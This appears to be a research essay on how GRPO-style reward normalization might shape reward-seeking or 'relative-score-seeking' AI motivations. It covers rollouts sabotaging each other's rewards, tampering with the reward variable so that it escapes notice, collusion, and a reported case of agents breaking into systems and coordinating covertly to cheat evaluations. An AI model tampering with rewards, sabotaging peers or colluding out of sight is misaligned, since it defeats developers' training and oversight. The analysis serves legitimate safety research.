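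Suppose a change to the model would raise its success rate on one prompt from 50% to 55% and lower it on another from 5% to 2%. The average success rate would rise from 27.5% to 28.5%, so training with centering alone favours the change. With scaling and very large groups, training opposes the change because the loss on the hard prompt outweighs the gain on the other.

This distortion grows with group size, while the one that favoured B shrinks. This one disappears in pairs, because every pair with one right and one wrong answer has the same standard deviation. In groups of eight, a point on the 5% prompt counts 1.3 times as much as a point on the 50% prompt, and training would still favour the change.

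*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains why smaller groups weaken the effect. With groups of eight answers, a prompt solved half the time gets 93% of the update it would get in a very large group, but a prompt solved 5% of the time gets only 54%, because most of its groups contain no right answer. Reaching 95% takes groups of 11 answers for the prompt solved half the time and 69 for the prompt solved 5% of the time.

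The paper also simulated 6,000 prompts with groups of eight. Each prompt had its own parameter, so no trade-offs were possible and the success rate on every prompt would approach 100% under either method. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start averaged a 99% success rate with scaling and 88% without. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes this as a benefit, because dividing by the standard deviation works like a step size that adapts to each prompt and can speed up learning.

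## How would an agent seeking a high score differ from one seeking a high standing in its batch?

After whitening, an update depends on how each output's reward compares with the others in its batch. If a model came to care about its training signal, it might care about the reward itself or about that comparison:

- A *raw-score seeker* wants its own reward to be high.
- A *relative-score seeker* wants its reward to be high compared with the others in its batch.

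Both agents are hypothetical. A reward of 3 becomes 0 when whitened with 1, 2 and 6, but +1.41 when whitened with 1, 2 and 2. The raw-score seeker has no preference between these batches. The relative-score seeker prefers the second, and would choose it over a reward of 13 in a batch where the others score 11, 12 and 16.

A relative-score seeker might measure its standing by its score's distance from the average or by its whitened score. The same actions usually do best on both measures. It would compare itself with its group under GRPO and with the whole batch under a method like REINFORCE++.

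### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes a way to reason about such goals using *cognitive patterns*. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside a model that influences what the model does, such as a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab trash when trash is near. Training favours a pattern to the extent that the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that makes the model more likely to take actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. This definition describes a motivation's effect on behaviour and leaves open how the network implements it.

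Mallen's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a reward model's score. In simplified form, the causal chain is:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence on behaviour in deployment

Deployment here means the period when the model does useful work. We can judge a motivation by working out what an agent with that motivation would do, then following the causal chain from those actions to the influence they bring. An agent that only wants to pass correct tests gains less influence than it could, because it could also earn reward by passing faulty tests and pleasing the reward model. An agent that wants reward gains as much influence as possible, because in this chain only reward leads to influence.

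An agent might want to raise the reward recorded in a log file. As long as passing tests is the best way to do that, it does as well as an agent that wants the real reward, because passing tests raises both numbers. But if it can edit the log file without changing the reward used in the update, it can raise the logged reward without raising the real one.

*Screening off* explains which motivation training favours in such a case. One variable screens off an earlier one if, once we know the later variable, knowing the earlier one doesn't help us predict the result. In the coding example, reward screens off actions: two programs with the same reward get the same reinforcement, however they earned it. When pursuing different links in the chain leads to different actions, training favours an agent that pursues the link closer to selection.

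In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen cautions that the model leaves out both reflection, which might be the main source of an AI's motivations, and ideas that AIs pick up from one another during deployment.

### Kinds of fitness-seeker

Mallen calls an AI a *fitness-seeker* if it wants influence in deployment, or something shortly before it in the chain, for its own sake. A *schemer* wants influence only as a means to something else, such as long-term power. The essay for Redwood Research describes several kinds of fitness-seeker:

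| Kind | What it wants | When it departs from ordinary reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | High reward on the current episode | This is ordinary reward-seeking |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | High total reward after the current action, with later rewards discounted | When actions in one episode have different returns |
| Deployment influence seeker | To be the pattern that does the work in deployment | When high reward would lead developers to remove it |
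| Zero-sum reward seeker | High reward relative to other attempts at the same or similar inputs | When it can affect the rewards of other attempts |

An episode is the set of actions that share a reward, and it may span more than one transcript or only part of one. If a developer rewards a model separately for checking its own work, the check is a separate episode.

The raw-score seeker is Mallen's reward-on-the-episode seeker. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, every action in the episode has the same return, so a return-on-the-action seeker behaves identically. Seeking return and seeking reinforcement can differ when training limits how much each action can change the policy, as PPO does. Once an action reaches that limit, a higher return brings no more reinforcement, so an agent that gave up a lot for a very high return would spread less than one that pursued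 reinforcement directly.

The relative-score seeker is close to the zero-sum reward seeker, which Mallen includes in a short appendix list. But the zero-sum seeker compares itself with counterfactual attempts (ones the model could have made), whereas training code compares an output only with attempts it actually sampled. The difference matters in deployment, where there may be no other samples.

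### Where the normalized advantage belongs

Mallen's coding example assumes that training reinforces actions in proportion to reward. A footnote adds that standard algorithms are more complicated in ways that don't change the picture. Normalization is one of those complications, and it adds a link:

output → reward → advantage → reinforcement → influence on behaviour in deployment

Normalization also makes an output's advantage depend on the rewards of the other outputs in the batch. Once we know an output's advantage, learning its reward doesn't help us predict how strongly the update pushes on it, but if we know only the reward, learning the advantage does help.

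Mallen makes the same point about return, which screens off reward because the algorithm uses return to set how much it reinforces an action. If we extend the argument to the advantage, which is an inference from Mallen's model, a relative-score seeker pursues something one causal step closer to selection than what a raw-score seeker pursues.

Advantage is calculated for each output, but the same cognitive pattern may drive many outputs. If the same motivation drives every output in a group, the update gives it no net push, whichever output scores best. A pattern that wanted influence would therefore have no reason to care how one of its outputs ranks against the others, while a relative-score seeker would still want its current output to beat them.

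### Why ordinary training can't tell them apart

Suppose an agent's standing is its reward minus the average of its group of $G$ outputs:

$$r_i-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j=\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)r_i-\frac1G\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

In ordinary training, the agent writes each output separately and can't see or change the others, so it can improve its standing only by raising its own reward. If the other three outputs in a group of four score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, raising its own reward from 0.5 to 0.8 improves its standing by 0.225, three quarters of the increase. That fraction is the same for every action, so the action with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected standing. Both agents would therefore solve a problem honestly or exploit a faulty test, whichever scores higher.

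If the code also divides by the standard deviation, and the relative-score seeker wants a high whitened value, the two agents can choose differently when an option is risky. In the earlier example, the reliable method always scores 5, and the shortcut usually scores 6 but sometimes 0. The raw-score seeker chooses the reliable method because its average is higher. In a group of two, the relative-score seeker does better with the shortcut, whichever method the other output uses. GRPO with groups of two also reinforces the shortcut, so training here would favour the relative-score seeker. As before, a method with a lower average can't come out ahead this way when rewards are only 0 and 1.

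Woodruff and Mallen (2026) discuss a similar problem in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* They compare an AI that wants reward only on the current episode with one that wants reward for every copy of itself. If episodes are isolated, training may put little or no pressure on the wider goal. The two AIs behave differently once episodes interact. For example, suppose a model finishes a task and then enters a separate episode that rewards it for honestly reporting any cheating. The AI that wants reward only on the current episode confesses. The other might keep quiet so that developers don't close a loophole its copies could still use, and it would get a lower reward in that episode as a result.

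Woodruff and Mallen tentatively give a 55% chance that a reward-seeking model in the near future would care only about the current episode, and 45% that it would care about reward beyond it. One reason is that they expect some interaction between training episodes. These estimates don't apply to our two agents, but interaction matters for them too, because training can reliably separate them only if rollouts can affect each other's rewards. Which agent such training would favour depends on whether an output can gain by harming its rivals.

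Researchers have run into a similar ambiguity in a real model, OpenAI's o3. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a common reaction to o3's reasoning late in training was that the model was just a reward-on-the-episode seeker. The article argues that we can't tell, because the evidence doesn't show whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A commenter on the article disagrees, arguing that only a model close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker would cheat as simply as models do in that environment.

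Agents that behave identically in training may behave differently later. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen illustrates this with human motivations such as status-seeking and curiosity, which evolved in ancestral conditions and now lead people to live very differently.

### Where the two agents would behave differently

The predictions in this table are inferences from the definitions, not experimental results. They assume each agent has no other goals.

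| Case | Raw-score seeker | Relative-score seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Every rollout gets the same bonus | Welcomes it | Doesn't care |
| It can raise its own score alone | Does so | Does so |
| It can change the scores of others | Has no reason to | Lowers them, and won't raise them |
| Every rollout already has the maximum score | Has everything it wants | Is only tied, and can move ahead only if others fall |
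| It controls the reward variable | Sets its own reward as high as possible | Also sets the others' rewards low |
| In deployment, with no batch | Has no reward to pursue, unless training continues | Has neither a reward nor rivals, unless training continues |

The case where everyone gets a bonus affects a proposal for keeping reward-seeking AIs cooperative. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Mallen suggests giving such an AI most of what it wants as long as developers don't catch it undermining their control. For an AI that wants reward, developers could guarantee a reward of 1 on every task, with a small bonus for good work so that it keeps trying. They would compute an update from that reward but not apply it to the deployed model.

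An agent seeking a high raw score would be nearly satisfied with the guaranteed 1. But suppose four copies of an agent seeking a high relative score get the guaranteed 1 plus bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 respectively. Their whitened values are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60, the same as for rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Whitening subtracts the guarantee and scales up the differences between the bonuses, so the copies have as much reason to compete as they would for the larger rewards. If they cared about the unscaled gap instead, the smaller bonuses would give them less reason to compete, but the guarantee would still be worth nothing to them.

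Developers might instead put each copy in a group with seven deliberately poor answers. If those answers all got the same low reward, the copy's whitened value would be 2.65, the maximum for a group of eight. That might satisfy an agent that cares about its standing in the sampled group, but it would not satisfy one that compares its attempt with others it could have made.

Suppose every output in a batch of eight could score 1, but one scores 0.99 while the rest score 1. That output's raw score is only 0.01 below the maximum, but its whitened score is −2.65, the lowest possible in a batch of eight, instead of the 0 it would get if all eight scored 1. An agent seeking a high raw score might give up the last hundredth of a point for some other goal, but an agent seeking a high relative score would be much less willing to.

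Mallen argues that an AI seeking the reward used in the update would overwrite that number if a bug allowed it, even if its program failed the tests and the log showed a low score. An agent seeking a high raw score would want to make the number as large as possible. One seeking a high whitened value could reach the maximum by giving every rival the same reward and itself slightly more, provided the gap was large compared with the small constant in the denominator. A developer watching for implausibly high rewards might therefore miss this tampering, although seven identical rewards and one slightly higher one would also look odd.

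### What each would accept in an honest test

An *honest test* offers an AI something it might want in exchange for behaviour that reveals a bad motivation, and the developers keep their word. For example, they might put a model in an isolated container, give it full control of its weights and training process, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. Unlike a trap, the test doesn't depend on misleading the AI about its situation. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should take the reward even if it knows that the developers won't deploy it as a result, because it doesn't care about deployment. An influence-seeker should refuse, to keep its motivation hidden.

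The usual offer, high reward for this AI alone, can't distinguish a raw-score seeker from a relative-score seeker. An offer that also changes the rewards of others can. Suppose a group of four rollouts all score 0.5, the maximum is 1, and standing means distance from the group average. An AI that accepts an offer reveals its motivation and gets these changes:

| Offer | Change in its own reward | Change in its standing |
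|---|---|---|
| Its reward rises to 1 | +0.5 | +0.375 |
| All four rewards rise to 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Its reward rises to 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.075 |
| Its reward falls to 0.4 and the others fall to 0 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The raw-score seeker should prefer all four rewards rising to 1 over only its own rising to 0.6, and the relative-score seeker should prefer the opposite. The relative-score seeker should also accept the last offer, where it loses a tenth of a point and the others lose half a point each, while the raw-score seeker should refuse it.

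Making the same private offer to every rollout is different from giving everyone a bonus. Suppose each of the four can raise its own reward from 0.5 to 1 by revealing its motivation. If the other three accept, a relative-score seeker falls 0.375 below the average by refusing and matches it by accepting. If the other three refuse, accepting puts it 0.375 above the average. It does better by accepting in both cases, although none of the four gains standing if they all accept.

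This reasoning treats the other rollouts' choices as fixed. If the agent expected copies of itself to choose as it does, accepting and refusing would both leave it level with the rest, and it would have no reason to reveal anything. Mallen argues that, in theory, reinforcement learning favours agents that consider only what their own action causes, which suggests they would accept, but thinks such arguments are fragile in practice.

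All of these predictions depend on the AI believing the offer. An AI might suspect that developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train against what it did. A relative-score seeker would have to trust developers about the other rollouts' rewards as well as its own. Training against the results of honest tests could teach a reward-seeker to disbelieve such tests. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) adds that if developers withdraw every model that reveals itself, the remaining models will include some that have equally bad motivations but don't reveal themselves.

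Mallen's satiation proposal includes a procedure for measuring an AI's preferences with real payments. For a given task, developers look for a guaranteed payment that the AI values about as much as, say, a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most. The answers may reveal little, as a trial with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 showed. In one of two attempts, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, plus $5 for completing the task, and Mallen made the donation. In the other, it refused to choose. The model generally denied having preferences of its own, and it's unclear how much weight to give that denial.

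To test for a relative-score seeker, the same procedure would also need to offer reward to other rollouts. An AI that wanted a high reward for every copy of itself would prefer a rise for all rollouts even more strongly than a raw-score seeker would. Choosing that rise would therefore be evidence against relative-score seeking, but it wouldn't show that the AI cared only about its own reward.

### Would relative-score seekers collude less?

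Mallen suggests that zero-sum reward seekers might be less likely to collude. Even ordinary reward seekers have little reason to help one another. For example, if one copy of a model monitors another and cares only about its own reward, it gains nothing by hiding the other copy's misbehaviour, and might lose reward for doing so.

Reward-seekers could still make deals. Any copy that took control of the reward system could repay its helpers while giving up almost nothing. Mallen thinks that caring even slightly about other copies could be enough to make them cooperate, as could a habit of making mutually beneficial deals that require little of them. But a deal could also fail because each helper risks getting caught and might prefer to let others do the work.

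Relative-score seekers in the same group would lose more by repaying one another. In a group of 64, a lone winner has a whitened value of 7.94, but two winners get 5.57 each, and if all 64 win, each gets 0. A raw-score seeker could promise every member of its group the maximum score without losing anything, but a relative-score seeker has a reason to keep any alliance small.

This supports Mallen's suggestion, but only for rollouts that compete with each other. Under GRPO, two rollouts answering different prompts belong to different groups, so each could help the other without losing standing. The same goes for a model and its monitor, since the monitor's rivals would be other attempts at judging the same transcript. Whoever controlled the reward system could also give every helper a high standing by grouping each one with low-scoring rivals. Relative-score seeking would therefore mainly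 help prevent collusion among attempts at the same task, which usually can't communicate in training anyway.

Developers can also reward agents as a team. *Reward sacrifice generalizes from cooperative multi-agent…* (2026) hypothesizes that agents that each receive the sum of the team's rewards learn to give up their own score to help the others. Everyone on such a team gets the same reward, so an agent seeking a high relative score could only improve its standing against other teams.

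### When there is no batch

In deployment, a model may answer a single request with no grader, no group and no update. It is unclear what a raw-score seeker would do then, and Mallen considers several possibilities. The agent might *condition* on being in training, which means acting as though it were in training no matter how strong the evidence that it isn't. It might give more weight to its other motivations as it becomes more confident that training is over. Or it might reflect on what it wants, with results that are hard to predict.

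Training arguably favours conditioning, because an agent that relaxes whenever it thinks it is outside training will sometimes be wrong and lose reward. But this pressure may be weak if the agent never sees evidence of deployment in training as strong as the evidence it meets in real use.

The relative-score seeker faces the same uncertainty about reward and is also uncertain about its rivals. If it compares itself with attempts it could have made, as in Mallen's description, it can still ask whether this answer would outscore them. It would then usually try to write the highest-scoring answer, as would a raw-score seeker that conditions on training. If it cares only about answers that the code actually sampled, it has nothing to compare itself with. It might then imagine a typical training group, fall back on other motivations or look for something else to outdo, and the definition doesn't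 specify which.

If developers kept training the model on real use, there would again be a reward to seek, so the uncertainty about reward would largely disappear. The answers a relative-score seeker competes against would then depend on the algorithm. GRPO could not make its comparison with only one answer per request, because there would be no group. A method that whitens rewards over the whole batch would compare the answer with other users' answers to unrelated questions.

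## Can an output gain by lowering the scores of others in its batch?

Yes, if it can affect their rewards. Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers mentions this in passing: if one output in a GRPO group found a way to sabotage the rewards of the others, training would select for it. The reason is in the baseline. With a leave-one-out baseline, the advantage of output $i$ in a group of $G$ is

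$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

Suppose output $i$ does something that changes its own reward by $\Delta$ and the rewards of the others by a total of $E$. Its advantage changes by

$$\Delta-\frac{E}{G-1}$$

An output that lowers the others' rewards makes $E$ negative, which raises its own advantage. Raising their rewards has the opposite effect. If every reward in the batch changes by the same amount $\Delta$, then $E=(G-1)\Delta$ and the advantage doesn't change. Centering removes this shared offset even though one of the outputs caused it.

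Take four rollouts that would each score 5 if none of them did anything unusual. The table shows what happens when one of them acts differently:

| What one rollout does | Its reward | Reward of each other | Total | Its advantage | Advantage of each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Sabotages the others | 4 | 2 | 10 | +2 | −0.67 |
| Lifts everyone equally | 8 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
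| Helps the others more than itself | 6 | 8 | 30 | −2 | +0.67 |

The rollout that lowers the others' scores loses a point itself and halves the group's total, yet training reinforces its behavior. The rollout that raises all four scores to 8 gets no reinforcement. Training discourages the behavior that raises the total to 30, even though that rollout's own reward also rises.

Centering on the group average gives the same pattern, with weights of +1.5 and −0.5 in the sabotage row. If the code also divides by the standard deviation, the saboteur's weight is 1.73, the maximum for a group of four. It would also be 1.73 if the others had scored 3.99 instead of 2.

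### How sabotage could spread

Suppose each saboteur lowers its own reward by 1 point and every other rollout's by 3. In any group with both saboteurs and honest rollouts, a saboteur scores 2 points more than an honest rollout, so training keeps making sabotage more common. The group's total reward falls by 10 with each added saboteur, from 20 with none to −20 with all four. Every rollout then scores −5 and every advantage is zero. If one rollout stopped sabotaging, its reward would rise to −4, but the other three would rise to −2, so its advantage would be −2 and training would push it back toward sabotage.

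Rewards of 0 and 1 limit this incentive. A rollout that fails its own task scores 0, which can't be above the average of the others, so sabotage can produce a positive advantage only alongside a correct answer. The incentive is then strongest on tasks the model has mastered. If all four rollouts get the answer right, each has an advantage of zero. A rollout that gets it right and makes the other three fail has an advantage of +1.

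A model can gain this way without intending harm. A rollout that accidentally overwrites a shared file but leaves its own work intact gets the same boost as one that does so deliberately.

### How much the others' rewards count

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves a general version of this result. Apart from a positive multiplier and a constant, an output's average weight is

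$$\text{its own expected reward}+\alpha\times\text{the total expected reward of the others}$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the baseline. It is $-1/(G-1)$ for leave-one-out and group-average baselines, and 0 for a baseline that doesn't depend on the group. If the aim is to maximize the group's total reward, $\alpha$ should be +1. The proof assumes that the reward treats all the other outputs alike and that the model samples the outputs independently, so it doesn't cover agents that exchange messages while they work.

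Here is how much each action changes the acting rollout's weight in the example, compared with doing nothing unusual:

| Action | Group-relative, $\alpha=-1/3$ | Independent baseline, $\alpha=0$ | Team credit, $\alpha=+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotages the others | +2 | −1 | −10 |
| Lifts everyone equally | 0 | +3 | +12 |
| Helps the others more than itself | −2 | +1 | +10 |

With an independent baseline, an output can still gain by taking something from others, but not simply by harming them. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models (2025)* studies social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by acting against the common interest. It reports that ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning in such a game is enough to make language models fail in multi-agent settings, and that the resulting agents can exploit even leading commercial models.

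The negative weight has measurable effects in real training, although the test case involved diversity instead of sabotage. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, aiming to match how people there answered. Each answer earned reward for being common in the country and lost reward for each groupmate that gave the same answer. In a group of two, if the answers match, both lose the same amount, so centering cancels the penalty and only popularity affects the reward.

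The model should therefore collapse onto the majority answer, and it did. On 97% of test items, at least 90% of its samples agreed. The squared distance from the human distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. With an independent baseline, the distance was 0.13, and with team credit it was 0.08. The group-relative baseline did better with groups of eight, at 0.18, but was still much worse than team credit.

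Team credit, which the researchers call Team-GRPO, gives each output

$$A_k=R(\text{group})-\frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\text{group without }k)$$

where $R$ is the total reward. In the sabotage example, the group scores 10, and the other three would have scored 15 by themselves, so the saboteur gets $10-\tfrac43\times15=-10$. For a diversity reward, the code can work out the second term from numbers it already has. If the outputs share an environment, it would have to run the other three again without the saboteur to learn that they would have scored 15.

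### When rollouts can interfere

The incentive has no effect unless one rollout can change another's reward. There are three obvious ways this can happen.

*Spreadsheet-RL (2026)*, which trains language models to edit spreadsheets, describes how rollouts can interfere with each other in a shared environment. If several rollouts use the same workbook path, one can overwrite another's edits or corrupt the file that the reward is based on. The system gives every rollout its own workspace, and its tools reject a missing or invalid workspace identifier instead of falling back to a shared folder.

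Agents that share memory may be able to read and edit one another's notes. By leaving a wrong answer where others in its batch would find it, an agent would lower their scores and raise its own advantage.

A comparative grader ranks the answers in a group against each other, so each answer's score depends on the others even when the rollouts are isolated. Within-group win rates always have the same total, so no change in the policy can raise the group's reward. A group-relative baseline still gives such a reward 4/3 of its usual weight in groups of four. An answer that persuaded the judge to mark down the others would benefit as much as one that improved.

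Running each rollout in its own isolated environment closes the first two routes, but separate containers aren't always isolated. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026) examined 14 setups that developers use to evaluate agents. In one popular coding harness, mini-SWE-agent, two containers joined the same default network, and a program in one could read data served by the other. Harbor, another harness, created a separate network for each project, and the same kind of read failed. These were evaluation setups, but training code often runs agents in similar containers.

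Isolated outputs still share a baseline, so an output with an undeserved high reward changes the advantages of the others, as *STAR-GRPO (2026)* points out. But that output gains by raising its own score, which would help it under any baseline, whereas sabotage helps only when the baseline includes the sabotaged outputs' rewards.

Developers can also leave the environment shared but compute each rollout's baseline from independent runs that it couldn't have affected. A rollout then can't raise its advantage by lowering the scores of others in the environment.

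### The weaker version with a critic

Mallen adds that in algorithms with a value network, training might also select for antagonism towards rollouts on merely similar inputs. The value network learns what reward to expect on one prompt partly from the rewards on similar prompts. Sabotage that lowers those rewards would therefore lower the prediction subtracted from later outputs' rewards. If the prediction fell from 5 to 2, the advantage of an output scoring 4 would rise from −1 to +2.

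There are reasons to expect this effect to be weak. The critic usually makes its predictions before it learns from the current batch, so the saboteur still gets −1. The critic later predicts lower scores on those prompts, which raises the advantage of every output on them, honest or not, and a shift like that cancels on average. Sabotage would be directly reinforced only if the critic learned from the batch before the code computed the advantages. It might also be reinforced indirectly if it were already common, since a baseline that is too low makes a learner repeat whatever it is doing.

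Whitening the advantages afterwards, as OpenAI's 2019 code does, creates a more direct incentive for sabotage. Suppose the critic predicts 5 for each of four rollouts, and one rollout sabotages the others, ending with 4 while they get 2 each. Their advantages are −1, −3, −3 and −3. Subtracting the average of −2.5 turns these into +1.5 and three of −0.5, so the saboteur gets a positive weight even if all four rollouts had different prompts. In a batch of 32, a saboteur that lost 1 point and took 3 from each victim would have to hit at least 11 of the other 31 outputs to get a positive weight.

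### What developers have seen

Rollouts have affected each other in real training, but the published cases involve cooperation. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, the company reviewed its training runs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes rare cases in which agents had written notes into shared infrastructure, often as a form of memory. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they weren't alone and began using the same place to collaborate. Training reinforced this. In one run the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

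OpenAI illustrates the behaviour with an invented message in which an agent gives the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. If the training code compares only answers to the same prompt, this trade lowers neither agent's normalized reward, because their questions belong to different groups. Giving the answer to another agent working on the same question would lower the helper's normalized reward, because it would raise the average that the helper's reward is compared with.

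There is also evidence of accidental interference, though it comes from evaluations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that heavy agent traffic knocked out a shared software repository a few days before the break-in. During the break-in, one agent complained that another had changed files it had asked everyone to leave alone.

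None of these reports shows training reinforcing an output for lowering another's reward, and no published experiment appears to have tested for it. The incentive follows from the arithmetic of normalization, but whether it has ever affected a model's behaviour is unknown.

### Agents that gave up their own reward

The same investigation found agents helping one another, which is close to the opposite of sabotage. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found one another on an improvised message board, where they tried to work out how to cheat on the evaluation. Some risked ruining their own attempts by running experiments that would give the others information. Agents with identical tasks sometimes formed teams, and one passed its notes on to a newcomer with the same task. GRPO would put agents with the same task in one group and score them relative to one another, so an agent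 seeking a high relative score would have had a reason to keep its notes to itself.

The volunteers often sacrificed little, though. Many of the tasks were impossible, and several volunteers believed they had already lost their own score. One agent that agreed to end its run early reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another, which still expected to pass, removed its experiment minutes before submitting because the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to the others. The investigators didn't examine how training had produced this behaviour.

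One proposed explanation, mentioned earlier, is that OpenAI trained teams of agents on the sum of their rewards. In the four-rollout example, each member of such a team would get 10 after sabotage, 20 if nothing unusual happened and 32 if one of them raised everyone's score to 8. An agent that gave up 1 point so that the other three each gained 2 would raise everyone's reward from 20 to 25.

This works only if the baseline comes from outside the team, because subtracting the group average cancels a reward that all the members share. The code would have to compare the team with a critic's prediction or with other teams. If it used other teams, a team could gain by sabotaging another.

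Developers can also mix individual and team rewards. OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, had a setting called team spirit that ranged from 0, where each player was trained only on its own reward, to 1, where each was trained on the team's average.

In the online discussion of the incident, others argued that shared rewards aren't needed to explain the sacrifices. Agents that have learned to carry out subtasks for a coordinating agent might follow another agent's request even when doing so lowers their own score. The evidence partly fits both explanations. Some agents gave in to pressure from recruiters on the message board, while others started risky experiments unasked, reasoning that this would help their peers. OpenAI believes the improvised collaboration generalized from training in which agents worked together through an official tool, but that doesn't establish how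 OpenAI divided the reward.

### Relative pay and spite

Economists have studied the same incentive among workers. In 1981 Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed pay schemes that work like tournaments, where the worker who produces the most wins a prize. With two workers, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the amounts they produce, just as an output's advantage in a group of two depends on the difference between the rewards. Producing one more unit therefore improves a worker's chances as much as destroying one of the rival's units, and a bigger prize encourages both.

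Lazear argued in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) that a firm whose workers can harm each other, or need each other's help, may do better with a smaller pay gap between winners and losers, even if workers then try less hard to win.

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm tested this in *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), an experiment in which people did real office work and could misreport the quality or quantity of their rivals' output. The tournament raised effort only when sabotage was impossible. When it was possible, people sabotaged each other more under the tournament, and they worked less because they expected to be sabotaged. Isolated rollouts can't anticipate sabotage, but training still discourages honest work. In the four-rollout example, the three victims get an advantage of −0.67 for doing what they would have done anyway.

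Firms can shrink the prize gap. GRPO's scaling removes that option, because multiplying all the rewards by a tenth leaves the weight of each output in the update unchanged.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient (2025)* describes an extreme case in artificial agents that it calls self-sabotage, in which the training objective leads an agent to act against its own interest in the underlying game. In its example, an adversary that is rewarded only for lowering a victim's score chooses a move that leaves the victim with −1 whatever the victim does. With a group-relative baseline, the agent's own reward also counts, so harming itself is favoured only when the others lose more on average.

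Evolutionary biologists call it spite when an animal harms itself in order to harm another more. In 1970 W. D. Hamilton argued that natural selection could favour spite, and in 1988 Mark Schaffer showed why small populations matter. In a finite population, a type spreads if an individual of that type does better than the average of the others. An individual that loses $c$ to harm one of the others by $d$ lowers their average by $d/(N-1)$ in a population of $N$, so it gains relative to them when $d>(N-1)\,c$. The same formula applies to a leave-one-out baseline, with the group as the population. To come out ahead, an output that gives up 1 point to lower a single rival's score must lower it by more than 3 points in a group of 4, and by more than 63 in a group of 64. If it instead damages something all its rivals share, it comes out ahead when each of them loses more than 1 point, whatever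 the size of the group.

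## Could training produce either goal in a model that never sees its reward?

Training can reinforce sabotage in a model that has no goals. If an action leaves an output ahead of its group, the update makes that action more likely, whatever led the model to take it. Raw-score seekers and relative-score seekers, by contrast, choose actions to get a high score or a high standing in the group. To produce either kind of model, training would have to connect a concept of reward to the model's decisions. Some researchers doubt that this happens by default, partly because a language model never sees its reward.

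### Turner's argument that reward shapes habits

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that agents trained with policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO will not, in general, come to value their reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as "if there is trash ahead, grab it". Those computations aren't about the button, so the press doesn't strengthen a wish for more presses. Similarly, nobody would expect a robot trained in a blue room to put trash away for the sake of the blue walls.

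Turner disputes the claim that selecting for high reward will eventually produce an agent that wants reward, because this also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as wanting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things.

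Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the reward-maximizing policy, but they assume the learner tries every option. Under the same assumption, a person's brain would make them travel across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

Turner has since qualified the argument. In 2022, Turner thought an agent would be no more likely to think about reward early in training than about blue walls. In a 2025 note, Turner writes that this view overlooked pretraining, when a language model learns from a huge body of text. A pretrained model can already think about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training might well reinforce such thoughts. Turner now says the question has to be settled by evidence.

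### The model sees neither the reward nor the advantage

During a rollout, the policy reads a prompt and writes an output. Afterwards, the training code computes the reward, the baseline and the advantage, and uses them to change the parameters. The policy starts the next rollout with no memory of the last one. In an online discussion, one participant objected that many methods train a critic on the reward. Another replied that the policy still only reads its input and acts, because the code uses the critic's predictions after the rollout.

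The objection is stronger when the policy and the critic share parameters, as they do in many systems. The critic has to predict the level of the reward, so the shared parameters learn something about that level even though the advantages no longer contain it. If this made either goal more likely, it would be raw-score seeking. This effect doesn't occur in GRPO, which has no critic.

### Does normalization strengthen the case against?

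An answer's whitened advantage depends on the rest of its batch, whereas its reward from a consistent grader does not. In earlier examples, an answer with a reward of 3 had a weight of 0, +1.41 or −1.34, depending on the other answers in its batch. The model writes each answer without seeing the others, so it can't know the advantage as it writes. A relative-score goal might therefore seem even harder to learn than a raw-score goal.

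But an agent doesn't need to know its advantage to raise it. With centering alone, the option with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected advantage. With scaling as well, which option has the highest expected advantage can also depend on the neighbours' scores if some options are risky. Under GRPO, the neighbours are the same model's other answers to the same prompt, so a model that can estimate how well it usually does can also estimate their scores. For example, if a model solves a question half the time, a correct answer in a group of eight gets a weight between 0 and 2.65, depending on how many of the others are correct, and the average is 0.93.

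Training also doesn't need a steady signal for each output. It strengthens a motive if the outputs that motive produces score higher than their groups on average, however much the weights on individual outputs vary.

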